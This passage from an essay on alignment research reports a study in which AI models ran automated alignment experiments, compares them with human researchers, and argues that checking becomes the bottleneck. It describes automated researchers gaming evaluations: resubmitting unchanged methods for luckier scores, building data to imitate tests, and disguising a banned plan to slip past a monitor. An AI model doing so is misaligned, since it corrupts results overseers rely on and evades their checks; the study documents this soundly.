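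Even the largest model in the table is small by current standards, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures combined, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The comparison covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's training had to address many others.

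For a human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five automated researchers cost about $20 an hour to run, or roughly $130 for 6.4 hours, excluding the cost of the chips, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

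Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each human idea got one attempt, with no chance to revise it after seeing the result, while the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better. Surprisingly, giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

For sycophancy, 98% of the system's proposed methods used the same basic approach, which came from a well-known paper. When Chen and colleagues forced the system to propose more original methods, its best method for power seeking did much better in the open-ended conversations, but its best method for sycophancy did worse.

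Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other attempts, researchers built training data to imitate the tests, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

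The true rate of cheating could be higher, because undetected cases aren't counted. Opus 4.8 also did the final check on suspicious attempts, so the critic may miss the same problems as the builder. Chen and colleagues warn that a system that optimizes harder for a high score could tamper with the scoring.

### Checking as the scarce work

The system works without much human criticism because a program can score each method. Judging all 1,601 methods by reading each for an hour would take one person 40 working weeks. For a problem like ELK, where no test can settle whether a method works, people or other AI systems would have to do that reading.

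Where testing is slow, AI may produce ideas faster than anyone can check them. The backlog of untested ideas can then grow even while research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten ideas a month and test all ten. If AI lets it think of 20 and test 15, it tests 50% more ideas than before, but its backlog grows by five every month.

If checking becomes the scarce work in alignment research, people may complain of too little criticism instead of too much. Habryka estimated that a good answer takes five times as long to write as the criticism it answers. But when a model can produce a plausible proposal in minutes, the critic may have to do most of the work. In cryptography, people have already taken longer to check an attack on a shortened cipher than a model took to find it.

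In the earlier example of strict and lenient reviewers, leniency worked better when researchers could test everything that passed. Out of every 100 proposals, the strict reviewer passed 3 sound and 4.75 unsound ones, and the lenient reviewer passed 4.75 sound and 38 unsound ones. If AI supplied as many proposals as anyone wanted but researchers could run only 40 tests, the lenient reviewer's choices would yield about 4 sound proposals and the strict reviewer's about 15.

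The strict reviewer, though, has to read more than 500 proposals to fill those 40 tests, while the lenient one reads fewer than 100. Strictness is therefore worthwhile when reading takes far fewer resources than testing. Tests on the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied take so few resources that trying nearly everything makes more sense. Stricter review is more useful for methods that need weeks of training on a large model, or that researchers can't test at all.

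Checking may not stay scarce, because AI can do some of it. A model found the attack that ended HAWK's candidacy. Cryptographers could confirm that attack by running a program, but if an AI reviewer rates a plan for controlling a much more capable system as sound, someone still has to decide whether to trust that rating. The company that wants to use the plan may also have trained the reviewer.

Machine-written proposals also don't replace every proposal that criticism discourages. The automated researchers in Anthropic's study mostly varied known methods to improve scores that people had chosen. If harsh comments stop someone from suggesting a new way to measure deception, or a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test for, a thousand more attempts at the existing tests won't make up for it. Human newcomers could also find it harder to get feedback, since readers with hundreds of machine-written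 proposals to review will have less time to explain to a first-time author what is wrong with theirs.
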